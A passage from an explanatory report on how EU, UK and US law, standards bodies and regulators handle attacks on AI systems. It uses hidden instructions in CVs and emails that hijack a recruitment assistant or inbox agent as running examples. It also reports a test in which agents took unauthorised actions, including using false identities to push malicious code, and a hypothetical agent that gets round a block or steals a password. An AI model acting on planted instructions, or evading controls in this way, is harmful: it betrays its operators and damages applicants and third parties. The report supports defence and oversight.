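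Like the ETSI standard, the article sets no success rate, number of attempts or type of attacker. If the software firm's tests show that its assistant follows 3% of hidden instructions, nobody can tell from the text whether that is good enough. But an organisation can ignore the ETSI standard without being fined, while breaching the article can bring a large penalty. A vague duty with a large penalty may make careful firms overspend, while careless ones may bet that a regulator won't be able to prove their security was inappropriate.

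Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage ways of measuring accuracy and robustness. This requirement doesn't mention cybersecurity, although the phrase "any other relevant performance metrics" is wide enough to include it.

The ETSI standard only recommends that developers share their test results, but Article 13 of the Act requires the instructions for a high-risk system to state the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity for which the provider tested it, and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect that level. The software firm would therefore have to give the employer some account of its 3%. Article 13 doesn't prescribe a format, so the firm might give only a vague description, and the employer would have to press for the number.

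### How a provider shows compliance, and what it risks

For most high-risk systems in the eight areas, including recruitment tools, the provider itself assesses whether the system meets the Act's requirements. It also documents the system, signs a declaration and registers the system in an EU database. Independent assessors are involved mainly for some biometric systems and for products that already need outside approval.

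If a provider follows a harmonised standard, authorities must presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. A harmonised standard is a European standard that the Commission has requested and then listed in the EU's Official Journal. The ETSI standard doesn't have this status, so following it may help a provider argue that its system complies, but authorities don't have to presume that it does.

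Fines for breaking these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Mondaq (2026). For small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two is the limit, and the July amendments extended this rule to companies with fewer than 750 employees that meet certain financial limits. A software firm with 60 staff and a turnover of €8 million would therefore risk at most €240,000, while a multinational with a turnover of €10 billion would risk up to €300 million. Much recruitment software comes from small firms, and €240,000 may be less than it would cost to test and rebuild a product properly.

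### The deployer's duties

Article 26 applies to deployers, the Act's name for deploying organisations. It doesn't mention attacks, but several of its duties would help against them. The employer must:

- use the system according to the provider's instructions
- give the job of overseeing it to people with the necessary competence, training and authority
- monitor it, and inform the provider where relevant
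- keep the logs it controls for at least six months
- tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them.

If the employer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or rights, it must stop using it and tell the provider and the authorities. The ETSI standard doesn't require the employer to warn the software firm. The employer still has to decide whether one applicant's white text is serious enough to trigger these duties. A single CV probably isn't, but a trick that has worked on the assistant for months and disadvantaged honest applicants might be.

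Article 26 doesn't require least privilege, but it can have a similar effect because customers must follow the provider's instructions. If those instructions say that a person must approve every job offer, an employer that switches off approval breaks the law. This gives the provider some control over how customers use its product, but also a reason to write very restrictive instructions and blame customers who don't follow them. The Act limits this somewhat by requiring the provider to design for reasonably foreseeable misuse.

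### Testing the most capable models

The rules for general-purpose models, such as the one behind the recruitment assistant, have applied since August 2025. Article 55 sets extra duties for developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. These developers must conduct and document adversarial testing, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the computers it runs on.

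Article 55 is the only one of these duties that already requires a developer to attack its own AI. The developer must use this testing to identify and mitigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale harm to public health, safety, security or society. A model could do well on those tests and still obey an instruction hidden in a CV, so the software firm can't treat its supplier's compliance with Article 55 as evidence that its own product is secure. Article 55 also requires the developer to protect the model, which is directly relevant to theft.

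The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. By late November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). National enforcement is less advanced in some countries. In July, for example, Mondaq reported that Romania had named its authorities but was still preparing the law that sets out their procedures.

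### The postponement

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, the amending regulation came into force and moved them.

| Type of system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Systems in the eight areas, such as recruitment tools | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The European Commission justified its proposal by saying that standards and guidance were missing and that member states were late in naming national authorities and assessment bodies. Companies would have faced higher costs and would not have known what they had to do to comply. The Commission originally wanted the start date to depend on when this support was ready, but legislators chose fixed dates instead, as the law firm A&O Shearman (2026) notes. Parliament approved the change by 423 votes to 57,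 with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026).

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and the changes "more cosmetic than real", so the EU has only gained time. Civil society groups object from the opposite direction and want leaders to back full enforcement, Uuk reports.

For security, the Commission's reasons for delay have some merit. The law requires "appropriate" security but sets no numerical threshold, so without a standard, providers and regulators would mostly have been guessing whether a system complied. But attackers are already hiding instructions on web pages, and a provider doesn't need a standard to limit what its assistant can do. The EU could have started with the clearer duties, such as keeping logs and disclosing test results, and postponed the rest.

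Because the dates are fixed, the duties will apply even if the standards are late again, unless legislators change the law a second time.

Article 111 is less noticed than the dates but may matter more. It exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, until somebody significantly changes their design. If the software firm sells its first copy in November 2027, it can still sell the same version in 2029 without ever having complied with Article 15. In practice, most AI products change too often to stay exempt for long. But the rule creates a bad incentive, because a firm might put off switching to a model that better resists prompt injection if its lawyers think the switch would count as a significant change. The exemption is narrower for systems that public authorities use, which must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

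### Does the standard exist yet?

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing a standard, prEN 18282, to support Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act, but it is still a draft at the last public stage. The front page of the May 2026 version, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), carries the warning "This document is not a European Standard". The public could comment until 15 July, according to the German standards body DIN's listing, *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The drafters then have to deal with the comments and win a vote, and the Commission has to list the standard in the Official Journal before anyone can rely on it for a presumption of conformity.

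Another AI Act standard, on quality management, was further along, and its approval vote closed in June (iTeh Standards, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026). It would help the software firm organise its paperwork, but it doesn't specify how well the assistant must resist attacks.

The draft follows Article 15 closely, with separate parts on preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling each of the five listed problems. It also covers testing, including red teaming and assumptions about how much the attacker knows. According to StandICT.eu's summary, *Artificial intelligence*, the draft is meant to provide "objective criteria" for decisions about technical solutions.

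The contents page gives some reason to doubt that these criteria will settle the matter. The section on acceptance criteria starts on the same page as the next chapter, so it takes up less than a page. Threats to generative AI, which would include prompt injection, get about one page, and data poisoning gets about two. A short section can still set a numerical threshold. But if the final text leaves the threshold to each provider, the standard will only give providers a procedure for deciding what is "appropriate".

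The people who write the standard have a lot of influence over what the law means. In November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make sure that the standards bodies work more transparently (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). DIN was charging at least €149.80 for a copy of the draft.

### What the Cyber Resilience Act covers

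The Cyber Resilience Act applies to "products with digital elements", meaning software and hardware that can exchange data, whether or not they contain AI. Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act’s Reporting Started Last Friday, September 11* (2026) explains that the Act covers software people install, such as a phone app or browser extension. It also covers remote processing that the manufacturer designs and that the product needs in order to work. The Act doesn't necessarily cover software that runs entirely elsewhere and that people only visit.

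| Product | Probably covered? |
|---|---|
| An AI browser or desktop assistant that people install | Yes |
| A camera or toy with AI inside | Yes |
| A recruitment assistant that works only through a website | No |
| The same assistant with an add-in for the employer's email program | Yes, including the software firm's own servers that the add-in needs |

So a company's duties may depend on whether its customers download anything, which has little to do with how dangerous the product is. The rented model behind the assistant is a harder case because the software firm doesn't design it. The model company's servers may therefore fall outside the Act even when the add-in is covered, but the software firm would still be responsible for the security of the product it sells.

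If a high-risk AI system also falls under the Cyber Resilience Act, and its maker shows that it meets that Act's essential security requirements, the law treats it as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act. This saves companies from proving the same thing twice. The July amendments wrote the rule into the AI Act itself to make it easier to find. A maker might, however, do well on passwords and updates and barely consider poisoned data. Under the Cyber Resilience Act's preamble, the risk assessment for such systems should therefore cover data poisoning and adversarial attacks. Much of the protection against these attacks will depend on how seriously assessors take that passage.

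The Cyber Resilience Act's main requirements apply from 11 December 2027, nine days after Article 15 begins to apply to recruitment tools. The first European standard supporting the Act came out on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

### Reporting a weakness that has no patch

One part of the Cyber Resilience Act already applies. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting (European Commission, *Safer and more secure digital products*, 2026). ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency, opened its reporting website the same day (Help Net Security, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, 2026). The duty also covers products that were on sale before that date (Mondaq, *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident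 Reporting Requirements Now Apply*).

A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that a vulnerability in its product is being exploited, and a fuller notice within 72 hours. It must send a final report within 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure becomes available. The reports go to a national incident response team and to ENISA, and the manufacturer must also tell affected users.

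The duty to report starts only when there is reliable evidence that somebody has exploited the weakness without the system owner's permission. Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* notes that a previously unknown flaw doesn't count by itself. EchoLeak would not have been reportable if Microsoft is right that nobody exploited it. Neither would the calendar attack that LayerX demonstrated, unless a criminal had already used it.

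Suppose instead that the software firm learns that applicants have been using white text successfully at several employers that had installed the email add-in. The firm may investigate briefly, since it counts as aware only once it is reasonably certain. The 24 hours then start, even though the firm has no complete fix to report.

The first two notices are due whether or not a fix exists, and the 72-hour notice must include any steps that users can take, such as switching off automatic invitations. Mitigating measures also start the 14-day period for the final report, so a new filter or a narrower permission would probably count. If the firm did nothing, the final report would never be due. That looks like a loophole, although the firm's customers and the authorities would already know about the weakness.

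It is less clear what counts as one vulnerability. If prompt injection is a single weakness of the assistant, the firm might report it once and treat later attacks as already reported. If every sentence that works as an attack is a new vulnerability, the firm could be filing reports every day. It would have to type each one into a web form, because the first version of ENISA's platform doesn't accept automated submissions. Each route through the product, such as "text in an uploaded CV can trigger an email", should probably count as one vulnerability, because the route is what the firm can change and what other employers need to know about.

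A bigger conflict will come in December 2027, when the Act starts requiring manufacturers, on the basis of a risk assessment, to sell products without "known exploitable vulnerabilities". Read literally, this could keep almost any assistant that reads strangers' text off the market, because its maker knows that some instructions hidden in that text will work. Regulators are unlikely to want that. They could accept that a weakness isn't exploitable in practice if an assistant that follows hidden instructions can do no real harm, which would make least privilege close to a legal requirement. Until a regulator or court decides, a maker that has documented why the remaining risk is small will be in a much better position than one that promised there was no risk.

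### Data protection and laws outside the EU

The EU's data protection law covers some attacks on AI systems, though it doesn't mention AI. The employer and the software firm must both protect applicants' personal data in a way that suits the risk. If hidden instructions made the assistant send other people's CVs to an attacker, the firm would have to tell the employer without undue delay, and the employer would usually have 72 hours to notify the authority. An applicant who only improves their own ranking hasn't clearly caused a data breach, so this law gives less protection to the honest applicants who lose out.

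Outside the EU, the clearest provisions in force are probably in two US state laws that took effect in January 2026. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework that includes how they protect unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) from unauthorised modification or transfer. The act covers theft and tampering, but not poisoned data or prompt injection. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act does not require adversarial testing or red teaming, but a company that discovers its own violation this way can use that as a defence against liability.

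South Korea's AI Basic Act, also in force since January 2026, is more general. Developers of the systems trained with the most computing power must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life. This duty could easily cover attacks, though not explicitly. China's 2023 measures on generative AI focus on content, training data and users' personal information.

### The recruitment assistant now and in December 2027

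In the EU today, both the software firm and the employer must protect applicants' data. The firm must also make sure that candidates who deal directly with the assistant know it is an AI system and, if the product includes installed software, report weaknesses that attackers have exploited. The employer must take measures to improve its staff's understanding of AI. From 2 December 2027, the firm will have to show that the assistant is appropriately resilient to attack and disclose the level of security it tested for. The employer will have to follow the firm's instructions, appoint competent people to oversee the assistant, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is being used on them. These later duties won't apply to an assistant that was already on sale before that date unless its design changes significantly.

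## What security authorities and regulators do

Public bodies help protect AI systems by warning about attacks, writing security baselines (descriptions of the protection an organisation ought to have), testing models, coordinating the response to incidents and enforcing the law. The bodies that know most about attacks on AI usually can't give orders to private companies, and those that can mostly deal with much broader subjects, such as consumer protection or personal data.

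| Place | Body | Main work on attacks | What it can make a private company do |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | NCSC | Warns, advises and helps with serious incidents | Nothing |
| UK | AI Security Institute | Tests models | Nothing; developers choose to give it access |
| UK | Data protection regulator | Enforces data protection law | Hand over information, change its practices, pay fines |
| EU | ENISA | Advises, and runs the website for vulnerability reports | Nothing directly; national authorities enforce the rules |
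| EU | AI Office | Supervises general-purpose models | Hand over information, give access to a model, pay fines |
| EU | National authorities | Enforce product rules, including the AI Act | Fix or withdraw a product, pay fines |
| US | NIST | Writes guidance and tests models | Nothing |
| US | CISA | Warns and coordinates | Very little; its directives bind federal civilian agencies |
| US | NSA | Warns | Very little outside national security systems |
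| US | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Acts against unfair or deceptive business practices | Hand over documents, testify, obey orders |

### Warnings

In May 2025 the NSA, CISA and the FBI, together with the cyber security agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the UK, issued a warning about the data that AI systems learn from. They urged organisations to keep this data trustworthy and resistant to tampering (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems*, 2025). One of the main risks they described was data poisoning. Their recommendations included recording where data came from and using digital signatures.

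Like the hashes in the ETSI standard, a signature shows whether anyone has altered a file since its publisher released it. It wouldn't catch a harmful web page written in the hope that a developer would collect it, because nobody has altered that page. The advice therefore works well for curated data but offers little protection on the open web, where the 250 documents in Davies and Gal's experiment would most easily get into a model.

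Since then the NSA has focused more on attackers who use AI. ExecutiveGov's *NSA Issues Cyber Hygiene Guidance for AI-Enhanced Threats* (2026) describes a guide to basic precautions against automated break-ins, which followed an August advisory about AI-generated scripts aimed at Siemens industrial controllers. Precautions such as patching, network inventories and multi-factor authentication also protect the ordinary software around an AI system, but they don't stop instructions hidden in a CV. The agencies' main warning about such instructions in 2026 was the joint guidance on agents they published in May.

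### NIST's baselines, and why their names changed

On 29 September 2026, an executive order required US federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". According to ExecutiveGov, the order applies to official communications and documents other than statutes. In these documents the term now covers even a spam filter, though most people in the field use "superintelligence" for AI that is far more capable than humans. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models, became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and the NSA now has a Super Intelligence Security Center. NIST hasn't altered its older publications, so the same project can appear under two names.

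| NIST's work | Purpose | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| *Adversarial Machine Learning* | A shared vocabulary of attacks and defences | Finished; the 2025 edition is current |
| Cyber AI Profile, now Cyber SI Profile | Helps organisations set priorities for AI security | Preliminary draft of December 2025; NIST is reviewing comments |
| Control overlays, now called COSIS | Specific security measures for five kinds of use | A concept paper and one annotated outline |
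| Incident response guide, SP 800-61 | How to prepare for and handle cyber incidents | General edition of 2025; NIST plans an AI update but has set no date |

The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues is finished. A security team can use it to name an attack and look up known defences and their limits, but not to decide whether prompt injection deserves more of next year's budget than stolen passwords do. NIST intends the Cyber AI Profile, which is not yet finished, for that decision.

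The Profile builds on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which many organisations already use to plan their security work. The Framework divides that work into six functions (govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover) and then into smaller outcomes. For each outcome, the draft adds considerations specific to AI and a proposed priority (Mondaq, *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*). *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) has three focus areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and stopping attackers who use AI. Only the first is about attacks on AI.

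The public could comment until 30 January 2026, and NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) counts more than 1,400 comments. NIST then held three online working sessions in April and May. It had planned to publish the next version, the initial public draft, during 2026. In December 2026, NIST's *Cyber AI Profile* page still gives the status as "Reviewing Comments", so a final version is unlikely before 2027.

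The overlays are further behind. NIST has a long catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, which US federal agencies use to protect their systems. An overlay selects controls from that catalogue and adapts them to a particular situation. For instance, the catalogue has a control for least privilege, written with human users and ordinary programs in mind. An overlay for agents could specify that an agent loses its access to payments once it has read an email from outside. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five planned uses:

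- adapting and using a generative model, such as an assistant
- using and fine-tuning predictive AI
- running a single AI agent
- running several agents together
- developing AI systems.

NIST originally aimed to issue a first public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In January 2026 it instead released an annotated outline for predictive AI, which it called a discussion draft. The project page, updated in October, lists the change of name but no newer text. The property company's inbox agent would come under the overlay for single agents, but so far NIST has only described what that overlay should cover.

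The delay matters because the overlays would probably affect practice more than the Profile does. Agencies already have to choose controls from SP 800-53, so a vendor selling them an agent would have to explain how its product met the adapted versions. A smaller customer could then buy the same product and benefit from the agencies' bargaining power. But NIST is writing detailed measures for technology that changes every few months, so an overlay from late 2025 might already need rewriting.

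### Testing models

In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the US government test their models before release. *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* (Gold, 2026) reports that the agreements came a month after the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed governments and banks. By then, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had completed more than 40 evaluations. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the agreements also allow tests in classified settings, with evaluators from several agencies.

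Edwards adds that developers often give evaluators models with their safeguards reduced or removed. This makes sense for testing how much a model could help someone attack a power grid. But such a test reveals little about whether an attacker could hijack the product customers will use, because the safeguards are part of that product. A model that raises no concern in the test could still follow instructions in a malicious email.

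Government testers sometimes measure resistance to attack. In September 2025, the US centre reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than those built on leading US models to follow malicious instructions in simulated tasks. The UK AI Security Institute helped run the public contest described earlier. Results like these cover only standard scenarios, but they can help a company choose a model, and a company can't easily produce them itself.

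Neither government can force a developer to fix what its testers find. The US may get some influence as a customer, because the General Services Administration buys for other federal agencies and the centre has also signed an agreement with it to support evaluation during procurement.

Staff and computing power limit how much anyone can test. Jessica Ji, an analyst at CSET, told Gold that the US centre lacks the big technology companies' resources for rigorous testing. She thought the new agreements could give it more. That would be welcome, but a tester that depends on the companies for computers and access is in a weaker position to publish unfavourable results.

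### Coordinating the response to an attack

A public authority can combine reports of attacks from many organizations, provided that it receives them. For example, an employer that finds white text hidden in a CV to manipulate its screening software sees only its own CVs, and the software firm sees only what its customers report. If forty employers report the same text to an authority, it can recognize that somebody is probably selling or sharing a trick that works on their software.

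In June 2024 CISA held an exercise at a Microsoft office in Virginia, where more than 50 specialists from government and industry worked through a simulated attack on an AI system. SecurityWeek reports that the organisers counted an event as an incident if it endangered the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the system or its data, and disrupted the system's behaviour badly enough to need intervention. Hidden text that changes a ranking would probably qualify, since it damages the integrity of the result. The aims listed in CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise* include finding out what information companies and agencies could share and where their plans fall short. An exercise can improve those plans, but it can't show whether a company would share embarrassing information after a real attack.

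In May 2026 NIST brought together more than 400 people from government, industry, universities and civil society to discuss AI incidents. Their findings, which NIST published in the autumn, show why ordinary procedures work poorly for such incidents. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, tools that monitor networks, computers and user accounts may not detect a prompt injection. Disconnecting one computer may not stop a hijacked agent that can reach several other services. Investigators may also be unable to reproduce the attack.

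NIST plans to update its general incident guide in response. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes a possible split into two parts. Part A would cover cyber security incidents that involve AI, and Part B would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. NIST also wants to review its advice on logs, where investigators' needs again conflict with privacy. The road map has no deadlines.

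### Agents that nobody had attacked

In January 2026, NIST was still asking mainly about attackers when it invited industry to comment on the security of AI agents. It named hijacking, backdoors and data poisoning among the risks (Collins, 2026, *NIST Requesting Industry Input on Security Risks, Safeguards for Agentic AI*). The incidents that summer shifted its focus.

The UK AI Security Institute's test in July most influenced how people describe the problem. Agents took unauthorised actions involving real projects or people in 10 of 122 runs. One tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. Investigators found no resulting harm. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* rightly warns against reading 10 in 122 as a failure rate for products, because the testers had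 allowed internet access and disabled some safeguards. The test still showed that an agent can act as a hacker would without a person directing it to.

On 16 October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. They are mainly for organisations that let agents work on long tasks with little human supervision, though others can use them. The agencies created the term "control incident" for cases where agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's rules, controls or security measures. According to the National Law Review, an action is uninstructed only if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed it. The agencies therefore treat an agent's action as instructed if it results from a prompt injection or a deliberately planted backdoor.

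Behaviour caused by prompt injection therefore falls outside the definition. The property company's inbox agent shows where the line runs.

| What happens | Control incident? | Where guidance belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text in an email makes the agent change a plumber's bank details | No | General incident guide, and the planned Part A |
| Nobody tells the agent to change the details, but it gets round a block and does so to clear an overdue invoice | Yes, if the action is significant | The October practices |
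| The agent misreads an invoice and files the wrong amount | Probably not, since it breaks no rule or control | The possible Part B |
| Hidden text asks for one file, and the agent decides by itself to steal a password to get it | Arguably, as far as the password is concerned | Both |

It is useful to separate the cases because they call for different responses. After a prompt injection, staff should search for other messages with the same text and find out who sent them. After an uninstructed action there is no sender to find, so it makes sense to check other agents that use the same model. The agencies also had to distinguish their new term, "control incident", in which the AI system is the source, from the legal definition of a cyber security incident, in which somebody targets a system or its information.

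The definition depends on the cause, which investigators usually learn last. The person on duty at first sees only that the bank details have changed. They may not find the hidden text in the email until days later, and if nobody saved the email they may never find it. An organisation with two separate procedures could easily start the wrong one, so it would do better to preserve the email and logs in every case and decide the category afterwards.

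### Which procedure covers prompt injection

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, April 2025), NIST's general guide, sets out the existing procedure for any cyber security incident in any organisation. Nelson's slides for the May workshop, *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (2026), list an AI system as a possible "victim or target" and place that case within the working definition that NIST shares with CISA. A prompt injection against the inbox agent fits this description.

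Official guidance includes prompt injection, but until NIST writes Part A, little of it deals specifically with how to respond to such an attack. NIST's general guide covers every kind of incident, from ransomware to a lost laptop. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, has already published *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), which follows the structure of NIST's guide and applies it to AI. An organisation that needs a procedure now could use the two together.

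Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the agencies left third parties harmed by AI agents out of the October practices, and also points to the exclusion of prompt injection. Parnes co-founded a security company, so he has a commercial interest in victims seeking help, but his objection deserves an answer.

The agencies gave some attention to third parties. The practices listed by the National Law Review include notifying anyone whose systems an agent compromised, even if they weren't its final target, and sharing timelines and transcripts with them. But third parties have no procedure written for them and no right to receive any of this. A company that discovers an intruder in its system can follow the general guide whether the intruder is a person or an AI agent. However, only the operator has the record of what the agent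 was doing, and if the operator keeps quiet, the victim may never learn that an AI agent was involved. Parnes seems to be right on that narrower point.

Other countries have the same gap. Eurasia Review proposes a common form for reporting such incidents and near misses, which would record the agent's task, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, how it was contained and the effects. A similar form for prompt injections would help CISA or the NCSC see when the same attack affects many employers.

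### Enforcing general law

Investigators moved faster than the writers of guidance. According to CBS News, the FTC confirmed in mid-October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. It reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC didn't need an AI law for this because it can already investigate unfair or deceptive practices in almost any business. The European Commission was questioning the same two companies by late November. The attorneys general of California and Texas enforce the two state AI laws described earlier.

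These investigations mainly concern what AI systems did, not attacks on them. In an older case, the FTC applied the same power to claims about resistance to attack. In December 2024 it accused IntelliVision, which sells face recognition software, of claiming without adequate evidence that nobody could trick its system with a photo or video. The company settled, and the order bars it from making such claims unless competent testing supports them.

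A security vendor that promises to "stop" prompt injection takes much the same risk. The FTC needs no agreed success rate, since it can compare the vendor's claim with the vendor's own evidence. But a company that promises nothing is harder to accuse of deception. If a vendor sold an easily hijacked agent with a sentence in the manual warning about malicious instructions, the FTC would have to argue that selling it was unfair, which is much harder to prove than deception.

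### Regulators for particular industries

Some industry regulators can ask for evidence of security before an attack happens. In the United States, new medical devices that contain software and can connect to the internet must meet cyber security rules that Congress passed in December 2022. The maker must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a plan for finding and fixing weaknesses and a list of the device's software components, and must have processes that give reasonable assurance that the device is secure. The FDA can refuse to let the device onto the market.

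The statute doesn't mention attacks on AI, but the FDA connected the two in draft guidance of January 2025, which lists data poisoning, model evasion and model theft among the threats that makers of AI-enabled devices should consider. The maker of software that looks for tumours in scans, for example, would have to consider an attacker who alters an image so that the model misses one. The FDA can ask the maker to show that the software is secure before any patient depends on it, whereas the FTC usually acts after a company has made a false claim. This works because the FDA already reviews devices one at a time. Nobody reviews inbox agents that way, and doing so would be hard to justify for the thousands of small companies that use them.

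EU financial supervisors go further by requiring simulated attacks. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, larger institutions that supervisors select must undergo threat-led penetration testing at least every three years. Testers imitate real criminals and attack the live systems behind the institution's critical functions. If a bank uses a model to detect fraudulent payments, the testers could try to get a payment past it.

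A test of this kind is better evidence than a written assurance because it covers the whole system, including the staff who respond to alarms. But the rule doesn't require testers to attack the model when an easier way in exists, and real criminals would often choose the easier way too. A bank might also replace its AI model several times in the three years between tests.

### Advice without force, and remits that don't meet

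Lawyers expect some of the voluntary advice to gain legal weight. A National Law Review article predicts that the October practices will become a benchmark for whether a company acted reasonably, and a Mondaq article suggests the same could happen with the Cyber AI Profile. If so, a company that ignored NIST might have trouble defending itself in court, even though no law required it to follow the advice. These predictions are plausible because courts often need a standard of good practice and NIST's documents are easy to find.

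It would work unevenly, though. A company can't be sure how much weight a court would give a draft, and both sides could cite the parts that suit them. The October practices are finished, but they concern uninstructed actions. The May guidance on agents is more useful to a company that wants to know what protection against prompt injection is reasonable, but it leaves most of the hard decisions to the organisation.

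Agencies' responsibilities can also overlap. If hidden instructions made an AI assistant at a US hospital leak patient records, the federal health department could examine the leak, the FTC could examine what the vendor had promised, and a state attorney general could do both. CISA and the FBI would want information about the attacker, and the FDA might also get involved if the assistant counted as a medical device. Several investigations can uncover more than one could, but the hospital's few specialists would spend the first days answering similar questions from different officials while still trying to stop the leak.

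A small company may have the opposite problem. Suppose the British property company's agent pays £900 to a fake contractor because of hidden text in an invoice. The police can investigate the fraud. The data protection regulator has no obvious role unless personal data leaked, and the NCSC focuses its direct help on incidents of national importance. The AI Security Institute tests models but has no power over the firm that built the agent. None of these bodies is responsible for finding out whether the same invoice works on the vendor's other customers, so the property company is left to tell the vendor, and the vendor to warn everyone else.

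## Who pays when an attack succeeds

If the bank can't recover the £900 that the property company's agent paid to a fake contractor, the company bears the loss unless it can pass it on. It could claim from the vendor under their contract, sue for negligence or claim on its insurance. Individuals harmed by a defective product can also claim under product liability law without having to prove that anyone was careless. Fines under the EU AI Act or data protection law go to public funds, so they don't repay the victims.

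### Contract terms

Developers' standard terms leave most of the loss with the customer. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, customers decide what access and authority to give its agents. OpenAI tells them, "You are responsible for actions they take and content they share on your behalf." Customers must also set appropriate limits, review what the agents do and take responsibility for any purchases. Google's terms for Antigravity, a tool for building software with AI agents, make users "solely responsible" for what the agents do.

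OpenAI's service terms don't mention manipulated inputs. A customer could argue that an agent obeying a stranger's hidden text is acting on the stranger's behalf. OpenAI could reply that the phrase "on your behalf" in the terms describes only the content that agents share, and that the customer should have set tighter limits. OpenAI's argument seems stronger, at least against a customer that let an agent pay strangers without approval.

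A customer that proves a breach of contract may still recover little. With some exceptions, Anthropic's commercial terms limit each side's liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months and exclude liability for lost profits and data, according to a clause quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. For beta services, Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* set the limit at $1,000 or those fees, whichever is less.

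Under these caps, a vendor that built an inbox agent on Anthropic's model and paid £300,000 in fees last year could recover at most £300,000 from Anthropic, even if one malicious email template cost the vendor's customers millions. The vendor therefore has good reason to put a similar cap in its own contracts.

Developers have a fair case for the liability caps. They don't know whether an agent controls a £500 budget or a £5 million one, and a monthly subscription brings in too little to cover the possible losses on either. Large companies can also negotiate different terms, but the property company probably can't. English courts can, however, refuse to enforce unreasonable limits in a developer's standard terms.

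### Negligence

The vendor's terms don't bind a tenant or contractor who never agreed to them. That person could sue the vendor or the property company for negligence, but would have to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused a foreseeable kind of harm.

A victim of prompt injection can easily show that the attack was foreseeable, because developers publish the rates at which such attacks succeed. This weakens the usual defence that a criminal caused the harm. But nobody can completely remove a model's vulnerability to prompt injection, so selling a vulnerable model isn't careless in itself. The victim has to identify a reasonable precaution that the defendant left out, such as asking a person to confirm new bank details.

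The property company could foresee the attack too, especially if the vendor had warned it. Since everyone in the chain could foresee the attack, foreseeability does little to help a court choose between them. English and American courts are also reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses in negligence cases between strangers, and most losses from a hijacked inbox agent are financial.

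### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 law on defective products. It covers products that companies place on the EU market or put into service from 9 December 2026. A correction published in May 2026 changed the wording from "after 9 December" to "after 8 December", but some law firms still use the old wording. Older products stay under the old law unless somebody substantially modifies them, for example through a software update.

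The directive treats software as a product, including software used over the internet. The AI Act's "providers" count as manufacturers. Free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for its defects.

Only individuals can claim, and only for death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm; damage to property, unless they use it exclusively for work; and loss or corruption of data that they don't use for work.

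| Attack | Main loss | Could the victim claim under the directive? |
|---|---|---|
| An altered road sign makes a car misread it and crash | Injury | Yes, if the car is defective |
| Hidden text in an email makes a home assistant delete family photos that have no backup | Cost of restoring the photos | Yes, if the assistant is defective |
| White text in a CV pushes an honest applicant down the list | A lost chance of a job | No |
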